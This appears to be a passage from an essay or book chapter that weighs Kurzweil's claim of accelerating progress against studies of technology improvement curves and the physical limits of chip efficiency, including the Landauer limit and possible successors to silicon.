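Kurzweil applies his law to far more than computers. His list of milestones runs from the first cells, through the Cambrian explosion, when many animal body plans appeared, to humans and their inventions. The gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to a few years. The science writer Adam Becker, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), objects that people know recent history in much more detail than distant history, so any list they make will bunch up near the present. Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, and most of its biological milestones are steps on the way to humans.

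Suppose a historian lists ten events from between 10 and 100 years ago, ten from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on. The gaps between events will shrink in proportion to their distance from the present, whatever actually happened. A historian who did this in 1500 would have found history speeding up towards 1500. Each interval is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the rate of events always appears to become infinite in the year the list is written.

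Kurzweil replies that he found the same trend in lists of milestones from fifteen different sources. This is good evidence against the charge that he picked the events to suit his theory, but it does little to answer Becker's main point, because all fifteen look back from nearly the same moment and probably share the same bias.

The computing data are less open to criticism, since Kurzweil measured speed and cost instead of choosing important events. Becker objects that they leave out the abacus, the ancient Greek Antikythera mechanism and Charles Babbage's analytical engine. That objection is weak, because thousands of years of slow progress before 1890 would fit an accelerating curve. His stronger objection is that even if past technologies were replaced by better ones, the next may not be. A replacement may be too hard to develop, have a flaw that nobody can fix, or cost more than anyone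 will pay.

By 2001, computing had gone through four successions. Someone who knew nothing else, and began by considering every success rate equally likely, could use Laplace's rule of succession to put the chance of a fifth at (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83 percent. But people discuss computing because its progress continued, so it isn't a random sample. Travel speed had a similar record, with four successions by 1969 in Becker's account (trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets), and no fifth has followed in the 57 years since.

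Critics often compare exponential growth to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil answered that technology draws on the tools each generation leaves to the next and on human ingenuity in changing markets, and that neither will run out this century. He also listed many possible successors to flat silicon chips, including three-dimensional silicon, nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing. If each of five candidates independently had a 30 percent chance of success, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one succeeded. But the chances aren't independent, because every candidate has to compete with the same highly developed silicon industry, and they could all fail for that reason.

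Kurzweil's forecasts have a mixed record. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) called this sixth paradigm "three-dimensional molecular computing" and considered nanotubes the most promising option. Nanotube computers haven't replaced silicon, but manufacturers now stack silicon transistors and chips on top of each other, as the engineer Tsu-Jae King Liu, an Intel board member, explained to Becker. Three-dimensional silicon was on Kurzweil's list in 2001.

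Whether the sixth paradigm has arrived therefore depends on what counts as a paradigm. Integrated circuits still used transistors and mainly changed how factories made and connected them. If that was a new paradigm, stacking may be one too. If stacking doesn't count, the fifth paradigm has lasted more than sixty years, longer than any of the previous four, which would contradict the claim that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade. It is similarly debatable whether AI entered a new paradigm when developers added reasoning training to pretraining on text.

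The cost of computing gives a test that doesn't depend on labels. In 2001 Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity, by about 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, compares a forecast of about 10¹⁶ with Kurzweil's later data and finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude, which is between six and seven doublings. Computers kept getting cheaper, but the doubling time didn't shrink as he had predicted.

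The physicist Theodore Modis, who also fits an S-curve to the historical milestones, thinks Kurzweil has misunderstood what a series of S-curves adds up to. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that the envelope of the series is itself an S-curve, which flattens as its component curves run out. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four distinct waves over three centuries, until none were left to find. In Modis's model, the component curves get briefer and smaller as the envelope nears its ceiling. He therefore sees exhaustion in the faster turnover that Kurzweil takes as a sign of acceleration. Since faster turnover fits both views, deciding between them requires measuring the size of the steps.

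Modis argues persuasively that an envelope can saturate, but his chapter also shows how hard it is to tell when one is about to. He declared the internet boom over for the time being, saying that use in the United States had reached a ceiling of 72 percent of the population. He expected use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 to 33 percent in ten years and then pause before any new wave. By the early 2020s, use had risen to more than 90 percent in the United States and around 60 percent outside the two regions, without the pause he predicted.

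## What the records of many technologies show

People who write about progress usually pick their own examples, and a few well-chosen technologies can support either picture. Several research groups have instead collected records for dozens of technologies and tested which kind of curve fits them best. Groups that tracked the best product on the market found flat stretches and sudden jumps, while those that tracked costs mostly found steady exponential improvement.

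### Flat stretches and jumps

Two marketing researchers, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, tested the S-curve on 14 technologies from four markets in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). The records did not fit a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then improved sharply. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once and others never did, whereas in the usual account a new technology overtakes the old one once and stays ahead. Liquid-crystal monitors, for example, first passed cathode-ray tubes in 1996, fell behind for a few years and took the lead for good in 2001, as Sood, James and colleagues recount in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012).

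That later study covers 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. It has 804 technology-years of data, with one technology in one year counting as one technology-year. For each, it records the best performance of any product on sale, using the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt for lamps and stored energy per kilogram for batteries. It counts any improvement, however small, as a step.

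The typical step and the typical wait varied enormously:

| Technology | Average step multiplies performance by | Average wait (years) | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 1.1 | 19.7 | 0.6% |
| Liquid-crystal monitors | 1.6 | 3.3 | 16% |
| Magnetic storage | 1.4 | 1.3 | 32% |
| Optical storage | 3.6 | 10.8 | 13% |
| Copper and aluminium data cables | 12 | 5.2 | 61% |

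The researchers built a model called Step And Wait to forecast these staircases. It predicts how long a technology will wait before its next improvement and how large that improvement will be. Without the adjustments described below, the predicted step is

next step = (n × own average + c × general average) / (n + c)

Here n is the number of steps the technology has taken, and c is a constant that the researchers estimate from the data. A new technology has no steps, so its forecast is the average for all technologies. As n grows, the technology's own history counts for more. The predicted wait follows a formula of the same form. The forecast stays flat until the wait is over and jumps by the predicted step, then the pattern repeats. The full model also adjusts for when the technology appeared, how many technologies entered its market earlier, how many rivals it has, and its own earlier steps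 and waits.

Sood and colleagues used data from before 2005 to predict the last five years of data, 2005 to 2009, and compared Step And Wait with eight other methods. The errors below are medians across the technologies, in natural logarithms, so 0.13 means a forecast is off by about 14 percent and 0.45 means it is off by about 57 percent.

| Method | Error without adjustments | Error with adjustments |
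|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta model (irregular steps) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II (irregular steps) | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.55 |

Step And Wait performed clearly best on this measure, but its advantage was smaller on others. When the researchers expressed each error as a share of the technology's performance, the adjusted model only tied with the exponential, logistic and Gompertz curves. It was best, or tied for best, on 10 of the 25 technologies.

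More surprisingly, assuming that nothing would improve for five years gave a smaller median error than any unadjusted smooth curve, whether exponential or S-shaped. In the first two test years, the median error of Step And Wait was zero, so at least half of the technologies did not change, as it predicted.

Some of this staircase comes from how the researchers measured progress. They tracked the best product on sale, which improves only when somebody launches a better one, so the record has to consist of steps. The real finding is the length of the waits between steps. A wait doesn't mean a technology has reached its limit, because most waits in the data ended with another improvement.

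### Steady exponentials

A lamp's efficiency can stay the same for years while the lamp gets cheaper. Studies of cost therefore pick up improvements that Sood and his colleagues left out.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the inflation-adjusted cost per unit of 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas, including a general version of Moore's law in which cost falls by a constant percentage per year:

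y = Be^(−mt)

Here y is the cost of one unit, t is time, and B and m are constants that differ between technologies.

Its main competitor was Wright's law. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft depends on how many the industry has already built:

y = Bx^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w = 0.32, cost falls by 20 percent per doubling. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things.

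The researchers compared the formulas by fitting each one to the data up to some past date and checking its forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good.

The two laws perform alike because production usually grew exponentially too. If cumulative production is x = Ae^(gt), where g is its growth rate, then t = ln(x/A)/g. Substituting this into Moore's law gives a cost proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. If production grows at g = 0.3 and cost falls at m = 0.1, then w is 1/3, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by about 21 percent.

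In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) got a similar result for 51 products and technologies. They showed that Wright's law can forecast much better than Moore's only if production growth varies a lot from year to year. If production rises smoothly, nobody can tell whether costs fall because of production or the passage of time. For Wright's law, their test also used the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

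The difference between the laws matters much more once a market is full. In the example above, cumulative production doubles every 2.3 years. If annual production then stops growing, the industry's total output to date equals 3.3 years of production at the current rate, so the next doubling takes 3.3 years and the two after that take 6.7 and 13.3. Under Wright's law, each doubling still cuts cost by 21 percent, so progress would slow even without a physical ceiling, whereas under Moore's law it would continue at the same pace.

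The evidence on which law is right is mixed. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) describes two findings. For American military products in the Second World War, cumulative production and a separate time trend each explained roughly half of the fall in costs. In other technologies, performance kept improving exponentially even when the number of patents, a rough measure of research effort, did not grow exponentially. Both findings suggest that production isn't the whole explanation, but neither shows that progress would continue if people stopped investing in it.

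In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2016), Christopher Magee and colleagues measured performance rather than cost in 30 "technological domains", each a set of devices that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. Performance in each domain rose roughly exponentially, but Benson and Magee report in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) that the rates ranged from 3.1 to 65 percent a year. Performance doubles in about 23 years at the lowest rate and in 17 months at the highest.

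Singh and colleagues extended this work to 1,757 domains, which cover 97 percent of American patents. They couldn't measure performance in most of them, so they estimated each domain's rate of improvement from the position of its patents in the citation network. The estimates run from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 percent for a type of network software. The highest estimate is far above the measured rates they used to check the method. The estimates also assume that each domain improves exponentially, so they can't be evidence that it does.

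### How forecasts go wrong with time

If technologies improve exponentially, past rates should predict future ones, at least for a while. Nagy and colleagues found a simple rule for how forecasts worsen. If h is the number of years ahead, the square root of the error grows in a straight line:

√|log₁₀(forecast cost / actual cost)| ≈ a + bh

For all the formulas compared, a was between 0.16 and 0.19 and b between 0.024 and 0.028. With a = 0.17 and b = 0.025, a typical forecast is off by 9 percent after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten and a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

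Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain where such errors come from. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock whose typical size is K. Later years start from wherever the shock left the cost, so a lucky or unlucky year has a permanent effect. A forecaster who estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead should expect a mean squared error of about

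K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, because a small mistake about the yearly rate adds up over time. The factor in the middle allows for uncertainty about K.

Transistors had a drift of −0.50 and yearly shocks of 0.24 in their data. With those values the formula gives these typical errors:

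| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | Typical error, 5 yearly changes | Typical error, 37 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | factor of 12 | factor of 2.9 | factor of 1.8 |
| 10 | factor of 150 | factor of 6.4 | factor of 2.4 |
| 20 | factor of 22,000 | factor of 30 | factor of 3.9 |

A trend that has lasted for decades is a much better guide than one that has lasted for five years. But even for the twenty-year forecast from five yearly changes, the error is small compared with the expected progress. The true errors are somewhat larger than those in the table, because good and bad years tend to cluster.

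Farmer and Lafond tested the approach by making more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies. After they allowed for the clustering, the errors grew with time about as their theory predicted. Some trends broke, but not often or severely enough to make the forecasts useless. This counts against the idea that an exponential trend is usually about to end. If technologies had regularly hit ceilings within a decade or two, the forecasts would have been much less accurate.

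However, the random walk also has trouble with ceilings, because it can't predict a plateau and adapts only after one has begun. It forecasts continued rapid progress for a technology that is improving quickly, and no further progress for one that has stalled for five years.

### Why the findings differ

Staircases and exponentials can describe the same technology. Suppose performance doubles every five years in a single jump and doesn't change in between:

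| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.74 | 2 | 2.30 | 2.64 | 3.03 | 3.48 | 4 |

Someone who checks the staircase every year sees no progress in four years out of five, but someone who checks every twenty years sees 1, 16, 256 and 4,096, which is perfect exponential growth. A forecast of no change is therefore usually right for next year but far too low for 2060. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, a straight line explains about 75 percent of the variation in the staircase over ten years and over 99 percent over sixty.

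Much of the disagreement comes from the time span studied, because Sood and his colleagues tested forecasts over five years, and a single wait between improvements could last longer than that. The choice of measure also explains some of it. Average cost can fall a little every year as factories improve, while the performance of the best product changes only when a new model arrives. Buyers may also stop caring about the chosen measure. Early monitor makers competed mainly on resolution until liquid-crystal displays gave buyers a reason to care about size.

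Singh and colleagues add that S-curves tend to appear in records of single components, product generations or companies, rather than in the best performance of a whole domain. They cite the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who found that when a component stopped improving, the cause was often one company's situation rather than a limit on the technology. They also argue that a short stretch of a noisy exponential can easily look like an S-curve. But a short stretch of an S-curve can just as easily look like an exponential, and most of the cost records are short. Many of the series that Farmer and Lafond used have only 15 or 20 yearly figures.

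None of the six formulas that Nagy and colleagues tested has a ceiling either, so their results show that exponentials forecast costs fairly well, but not that they forecast better than S-curves. Sood and his colleagues tested three S-curves, and without adjustments all of them had smaller errors than the exponential. With adjustments, the exponential and the logistic were practically equal.

The selection of technologies also favours steady improvement. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, which few failed products have. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, petrol and refined cane sugar. Dropping them makes sense in a study of how to forecast improving technologies, but it removes the cases most relevant to how often improvement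 stops.

Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 were chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so those records end by then even if the technologies kept improving.

The selection hides differences like those among energy technologies. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about as much in the early 2010s as in 1890, and its price had shown no long-term trend for 150 years. American nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive after its commercial start in the 1950s. Solar modules appeared at about the same time, and their price fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Researchers who kept only solar modules in their sample would conclude that energy technologies improve exponentially.

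### Jumps worth a century of progress

Most steps in these records are modest. For *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched 37 technological trends for much larger ones. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once on at least one metric.

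The first nuclear weapons were one of the ten, because they released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. Another was the telegraph cable of 1858, which cut the time a message took to cross the Atlantic. A third was the George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931 with a main span nearly twice as long as the previous record.

These events show that progress can be abrupt, but ten events in 37 trends probably overstates how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. The size of the jump needed to meet the threshold also depends heavily on how fast a technology was already improving. If performance grows by 2 percent a year, a century of progress is a factor of about 7, which a new design or material might supply. If it doubles every two years, a century of progress is a factor of about 10¹⁵. A chip that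 was suddenly a thousand times better would represent only 20 years of progress under Moore's law, far short of the threshold.

A jump also isn't the same thing as acceleration, because the rate of improvement may be no higher afterwards than it was before.

### Whether the rates have risen

Sood and colleagues found some evidence that technological progress has sped up. Newer technologies tended to improve in larger steps with shorter waits between them, and growth rates rose over calendar time, with a correlation above 0.6. The researchers suggest better laboratories, more research spending and faster communication as reasons, all of which fit the accelerando picture.

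But the mix of technologies in the sample also changed. The oldest are mainly lamps and batteries, while most of the newer ones store, print, display or transmit data. In lighting, newer technologies improved faster, with rates of less than 1 percent a year for incandescent lamps and about 9 percent for LEDs. But in computer memory, magnetic storage, which dates from 1937, improved by 32 percent a year, while the four later technologies improved by 13 to 22 percent. Monitor technologies introduced from 1929 to 2004 improved by 10 to 16 percent a year, with no clear trend. Part of the overall rise therefore reflects the arrival of digital technologies rather than a general speeding up.

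The cost studies suggest roughly constant rates of improvement over the few decades that most of their records cover. Nagy and colleagues make an exception for information technology, which earlier work had found to improve faster than exponentially over long periods. They conclude that Moore's law is probably a good approximation only over short periods, and Farmer and Lafond suggest a limit of about 50 years. The long records that best support the accelerando picture, including Kurzweil's, therefore come from computing.

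## The physical limits of computing

The case for the accelerando picture depends heavily on how much further computers can improve. For about thirty years, chips improved in two ways at once. Moore's law describes how many components fit on a chip at the lowest cost, and Dennard scaling describes how each component's power use falls as it shrinks. Dennard scaling failed in the mid-2000s, but chips kept improving in other ways.

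### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of packaging over more of them, but it also makes a defect more likely, so the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put this number at 50, observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn a line through five data points. His law described the number of components that minimized the cost of each, although people now usually apply it to the largest number of transistors on a chip.

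Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 to three sources. Larger chips contributed a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, which left less of the chip's area unused. Little unused area remained, so he expected at most another factor of four from design and predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years.

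Chips have roughly kept to that pace. Intel's 4004 of 1971 had 2,300 transistors and NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 had 54 billion, according to *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (Jani, 2021). *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's newest AI chip, Rubin, has 336 billion. That is a doubling every two years since 1971. But Rubin is two large pieces of silicon in one package, and the number of transistors per piece has doubled only about every 3.7 years since 2020. The original law about cost has weakened too. The computer scientist John Hennessy (2020) pointed out that the cost per transistor was falling more slowly.

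Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed why packing in more transistors didn't have to make chips hotter. Suppose engineers divide every length in a transistor, and its voltage V, by κ. Its capacitance C, the charge it stores per volt, also falls by a factor of κ. Switching it takes energy proportional to CV², which falls by a factor of κ³. It can switch κ times as often, so its power falls by a factor of κ². Since κ² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the power per unit of area stays the same.

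With κ = 1.4, roughly one generation of chips, the results are:

| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2× | 2× |
| Switching speed | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Energy per switch | 1/2.8 | 1/1.4 |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged | 2× |

### Why Dennard scaling failed

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a few electrons still have enough thermal energy to get through, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In a hot chip, lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts multiplies leakage by ten (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, 2006). Making a transistor smaller doesn't reduce the electrons' thermal energy. Dennard's 1974 paper identified this problem. Cooling the chip in proportion to its size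 would have solved it but upset the other scaling rules.

At first, leakage was small enough for engineers to ignore. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues describe in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* how the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then fell in step with transistor size to about 1.3 volts. After that it hardly fell, because maintaining speed at a lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold voltage, which increases leakage. The extra leakage would have used more power than the lower supply voltage saved. Chips in the early 2020s still ran at about 0.7 volts.

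Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate once it was less than about seven atoms thick. Manufacturers largely solved this in 2007 with materials such as hafnium oxide, which work in a thicker layer, and transistors continued to shrink (The Shape of Code, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, 2026), but the voltage problem remained.

Chips had little room for extra heat by then. Designers had been doubling clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second, with each generation, faster than transistors were speeding up. Horowitz and his colleagues found that power per unit of area had risen 30-fold as a result, even though voltage was falling.

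### How chips kept improving

Clock speeds stopped rising. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, while the H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2022, runs at 1.83. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* attributes this to the energy per switch, which now only halved with each generation. A chip could therefore run twice as many transistors on the same power, but could not run them any faster. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

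More cores help only with work that people can divide up. If a share p of a task can run in parallel on N cores, Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95% of a task can run in parallel, 64 cores make it about 15 times as fast, and even an infinite number would make it only 20 times as fast. Rupp found in *40 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* that single-core performance was rising only slightly, although transistor counts kept growing exponentially.

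Graphics processors avoid most of this problem because they do the same arithmetic on thousands of pixels at once. Neural networks need similarly repetitive arithmetic, so p is close to 1. Designers also shortened the numbers. A simple circuit for multiplying two n-bit numbers needs about n² parts, so a 4-bit multiplication takes roughly a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. According to NVIDIA, Rubin performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers. (The 50 × 10¹⁵ in its advertising assumes the chip can skip values close to zero.) The length can be halved only twice more, to two bits and then one, so this source of progress will run out as clever layouts did in the 1970s.

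Stross expected computing to hit a performance wall like aviation's, and clock speeds did. Computing as a whole kept improving, but more slowly. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that the number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. The efficiency of AI chips has grown faster than that, by roughly 40 percent a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but still more slowly than the pre-2000 rate. Clock speeds, which plateaued when Dennard scaling ended, therefore fit the burst-and-plateau picture, while the overall trend in computing fits a steady exponential better than an accelerating one.

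### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy needed to erase a bit. Imagine a box with a single gas molecule, which represents 0 if it is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half, wherever it started. A piston can do this by slowly pushing in from the right until the volume has halved. A single molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work the piston does is

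W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The molecule's temperature hasn't changed, so its energy hasn't either, and all the work leaves the box as heat. At 300 K, this heat is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. No method can release less, because halving the number of possible states lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least that much.

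Today's chips use far more energy per operation than this limit. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips at 1.4 × 10²¹ four-bit operations per second. Including its share of the energy for cooling and networking, each operation therefore uses 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 25 million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

But each operation erases more than one bit. Ho and his colleagues estimate that a chip designed for maximum efficiency would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors per 4-bit operation. If, as a rough approximation, each switch erases one bit, the minimum energy per operation is between 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ and 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Rubin uses about 8,000 to 830,000 times as much.

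### How much more efficient chips can get

Conventional chips will probably never close that whole gap. A transistor that switched with only kT ln 2 of energy would make constant errors, because random thermal motion would often flip it. Chips also have to charge the wires between transistors. Ho and his colleagues add the two costs:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × c × L × V²

They assume wide ranges for every term:

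| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| N, transistors switched and wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| c, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The researchers drew many random combinations from these ranges. Their central estimate for the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five, so about two-thirds of the probability lies between 9 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶. They divide the ceiling by 16 for 16-bit operations, which gives about 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

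The estimate applies to digital chips that store information as electric charge, lose the energy of each switch as heat and separate memory from processing. It is optimistic in one way, because it includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out moving data to and from memory.

Newer chips have used up a little of this room. NVIDIA's B200, which data centres were installing in 2025, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts, which leaves a factor of about 130. NVIDIA doesn't disclose how much power a Rubin chip draws, as HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* notes, so the figures below use the power of the whole site:

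| Number format | Rubin site, operations per joule | Estimated ceiling | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 180× |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 170× |
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 340× |

The factor of 207 for the H100 excludes the power used by the rest of the server. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and counting all of that power raises the H100's remaining room for improvement at 16 bits to a factor of about 380. Energy efficiency therefore improved by a factor of about two at 16 bits in the four years to 2026. It improved by a factor of about 4.5 at 8 bits, because designers concentrated on the shorter formats.

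If efficiency keeps rising by 40 percent a year, chips will reach the central estimate of the ceiling in 15 to 17 years, in the early 2040s. A ceiling five times higher or lower would move that date by only about five years. Progress would probably slow before then, as it does on any S-curve.

The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can get. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. By the central estimate, that is enough for at most 1.7 × 10²³ 4-bit operations, even if the chips are free. This limit doesn't yet determine the price of computing, because chips still cost much more than the electricity to run them. Ho and his colleagues calculated that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years.

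### Memory, heat and factories

Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. In the figures Ho and his colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as more than 500 operations.

Memory speed is a problem too. Rubin's memory can supply about 38 trillion 4-bit numbers per second, so the chip has to use each number about 900 times to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. A language model that writes one word at a time for one user needs only about two operations for each number it fetches, so most of those circuits sit idle. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can use the same numbers for all of them. Manufacturers also shorten the wires by stacking memory chips and placing them beside the processor,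 but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists stacked memory and advanced packaging as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.

Heat limits how far stacking can go. In 1965 Moore argued that heat would be manageable because chips are flat, so every component is close to a surface that can be cooled. Each extra layer in a stack of processors would produce more heat without adding much surface. Even a flat H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre, roughly ten times as much as an electric hob. Rubin needs liquid cooling, with water that enters at 45 °C. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) points out that this is hotter than a hot tub. Water that warm can often release its heat to the outside air without a chiller.

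The most advanced chip factories cost around $20 billion each, and one of the newest machines for printing circuit patterns costs nearly $400 million. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips of the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now compete at that level. Rising cost is an economic limit rather than a physical one, so enough demand can push it back, as the AI boom has done.

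### Four possible successors

A reversible computer could avoid the Landauer limit because it never erases information. It runs each calculation forwards, copies the answer and then runs the calculation backwards to restore its memory. It also recycles the energy in its circuits. Charging a capacitor suddenly wastes ½CV², but charging it gradually over a time t, through a resistance R, wastes only about (RC/t) × CV². With t = 20RC, the loss is a tenth as large. Gradual charging makes the chip slower, so more hardware is needed to do the same work in the same time. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported a test chip that recovered some of its energy, but the chip is far from a competitive processor. Chips still use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires, so recycling energy would matter much sooner than avoiding erasure.

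Optical computing carries data as light, which loses very little energy over short distances, whereas the energy needed to charge a wire grows with its length. Optical links already carry data between racks in data centres, but ServeTheHome reports that the Rubin chips within a rack still communicate over copper. Calculating with light is harder, because light beams barely affect one another and optical parts are much larger than transistors. In 2025 the company Lightmatter described an optical processor that ran standard neural networks at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is roughly 8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, fewer than an H100 chip performs. Optical links have better prospects than optical processors, because customers already buy them and each sale helps to fund improvements.

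Chips modelled on neurons keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and many compute only when a signal arrives. IBM's NorthPole, from 2023, processed about 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics processor of the same manufacturing generation. But it holds only 224 megabytes, compared with Rubin's 288 gigabytes, so a large language model would need thousands of NorthPole chips. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, simulates 1.15 billion neurons on up to 2,600 watts. That is about 10,000 times the brain's power per neuron, although Hala Point can run its neurons faster than the brain does.

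Quantum computers can solve certain problems in far fewer steps, but they don't make ordinary steps faster. They would factor large numbers much faster. Searching N unsorted possibilities would take about √N steps instead of N, so a machine whose steps were a billion times slower would win only if N were above about 10¹⁸. In 2024, Google's Willow chip showed that errors can fall as engineers use more physical qubits, the quantum version of bits, to store one protected qubit. Large quantum computers need this, but it doesn't make them a general replacement for silicon. Loading large amounts of ordinary data into them is slow enough to cancel many of the theoretical gains.

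None of the four is close to replacing conventional chips. If the efficiency of conventional chips levels off in the 2040s, a successor has about 24 years to mature, which is how long the new technology in the earlier example took to catch up with the old one. Optical links and memory placed next to processors will probably help sooner, because chipmakers can add them to silicon chips without replacing the chips.

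### The human brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a hundredth of the power a site uses per Rubin chip, so physics allows human-level intelligence at that power, however one counts the brain's operations. This doesn't show that engineers can match the brain with silicon, or that 20 watts is the minimum.

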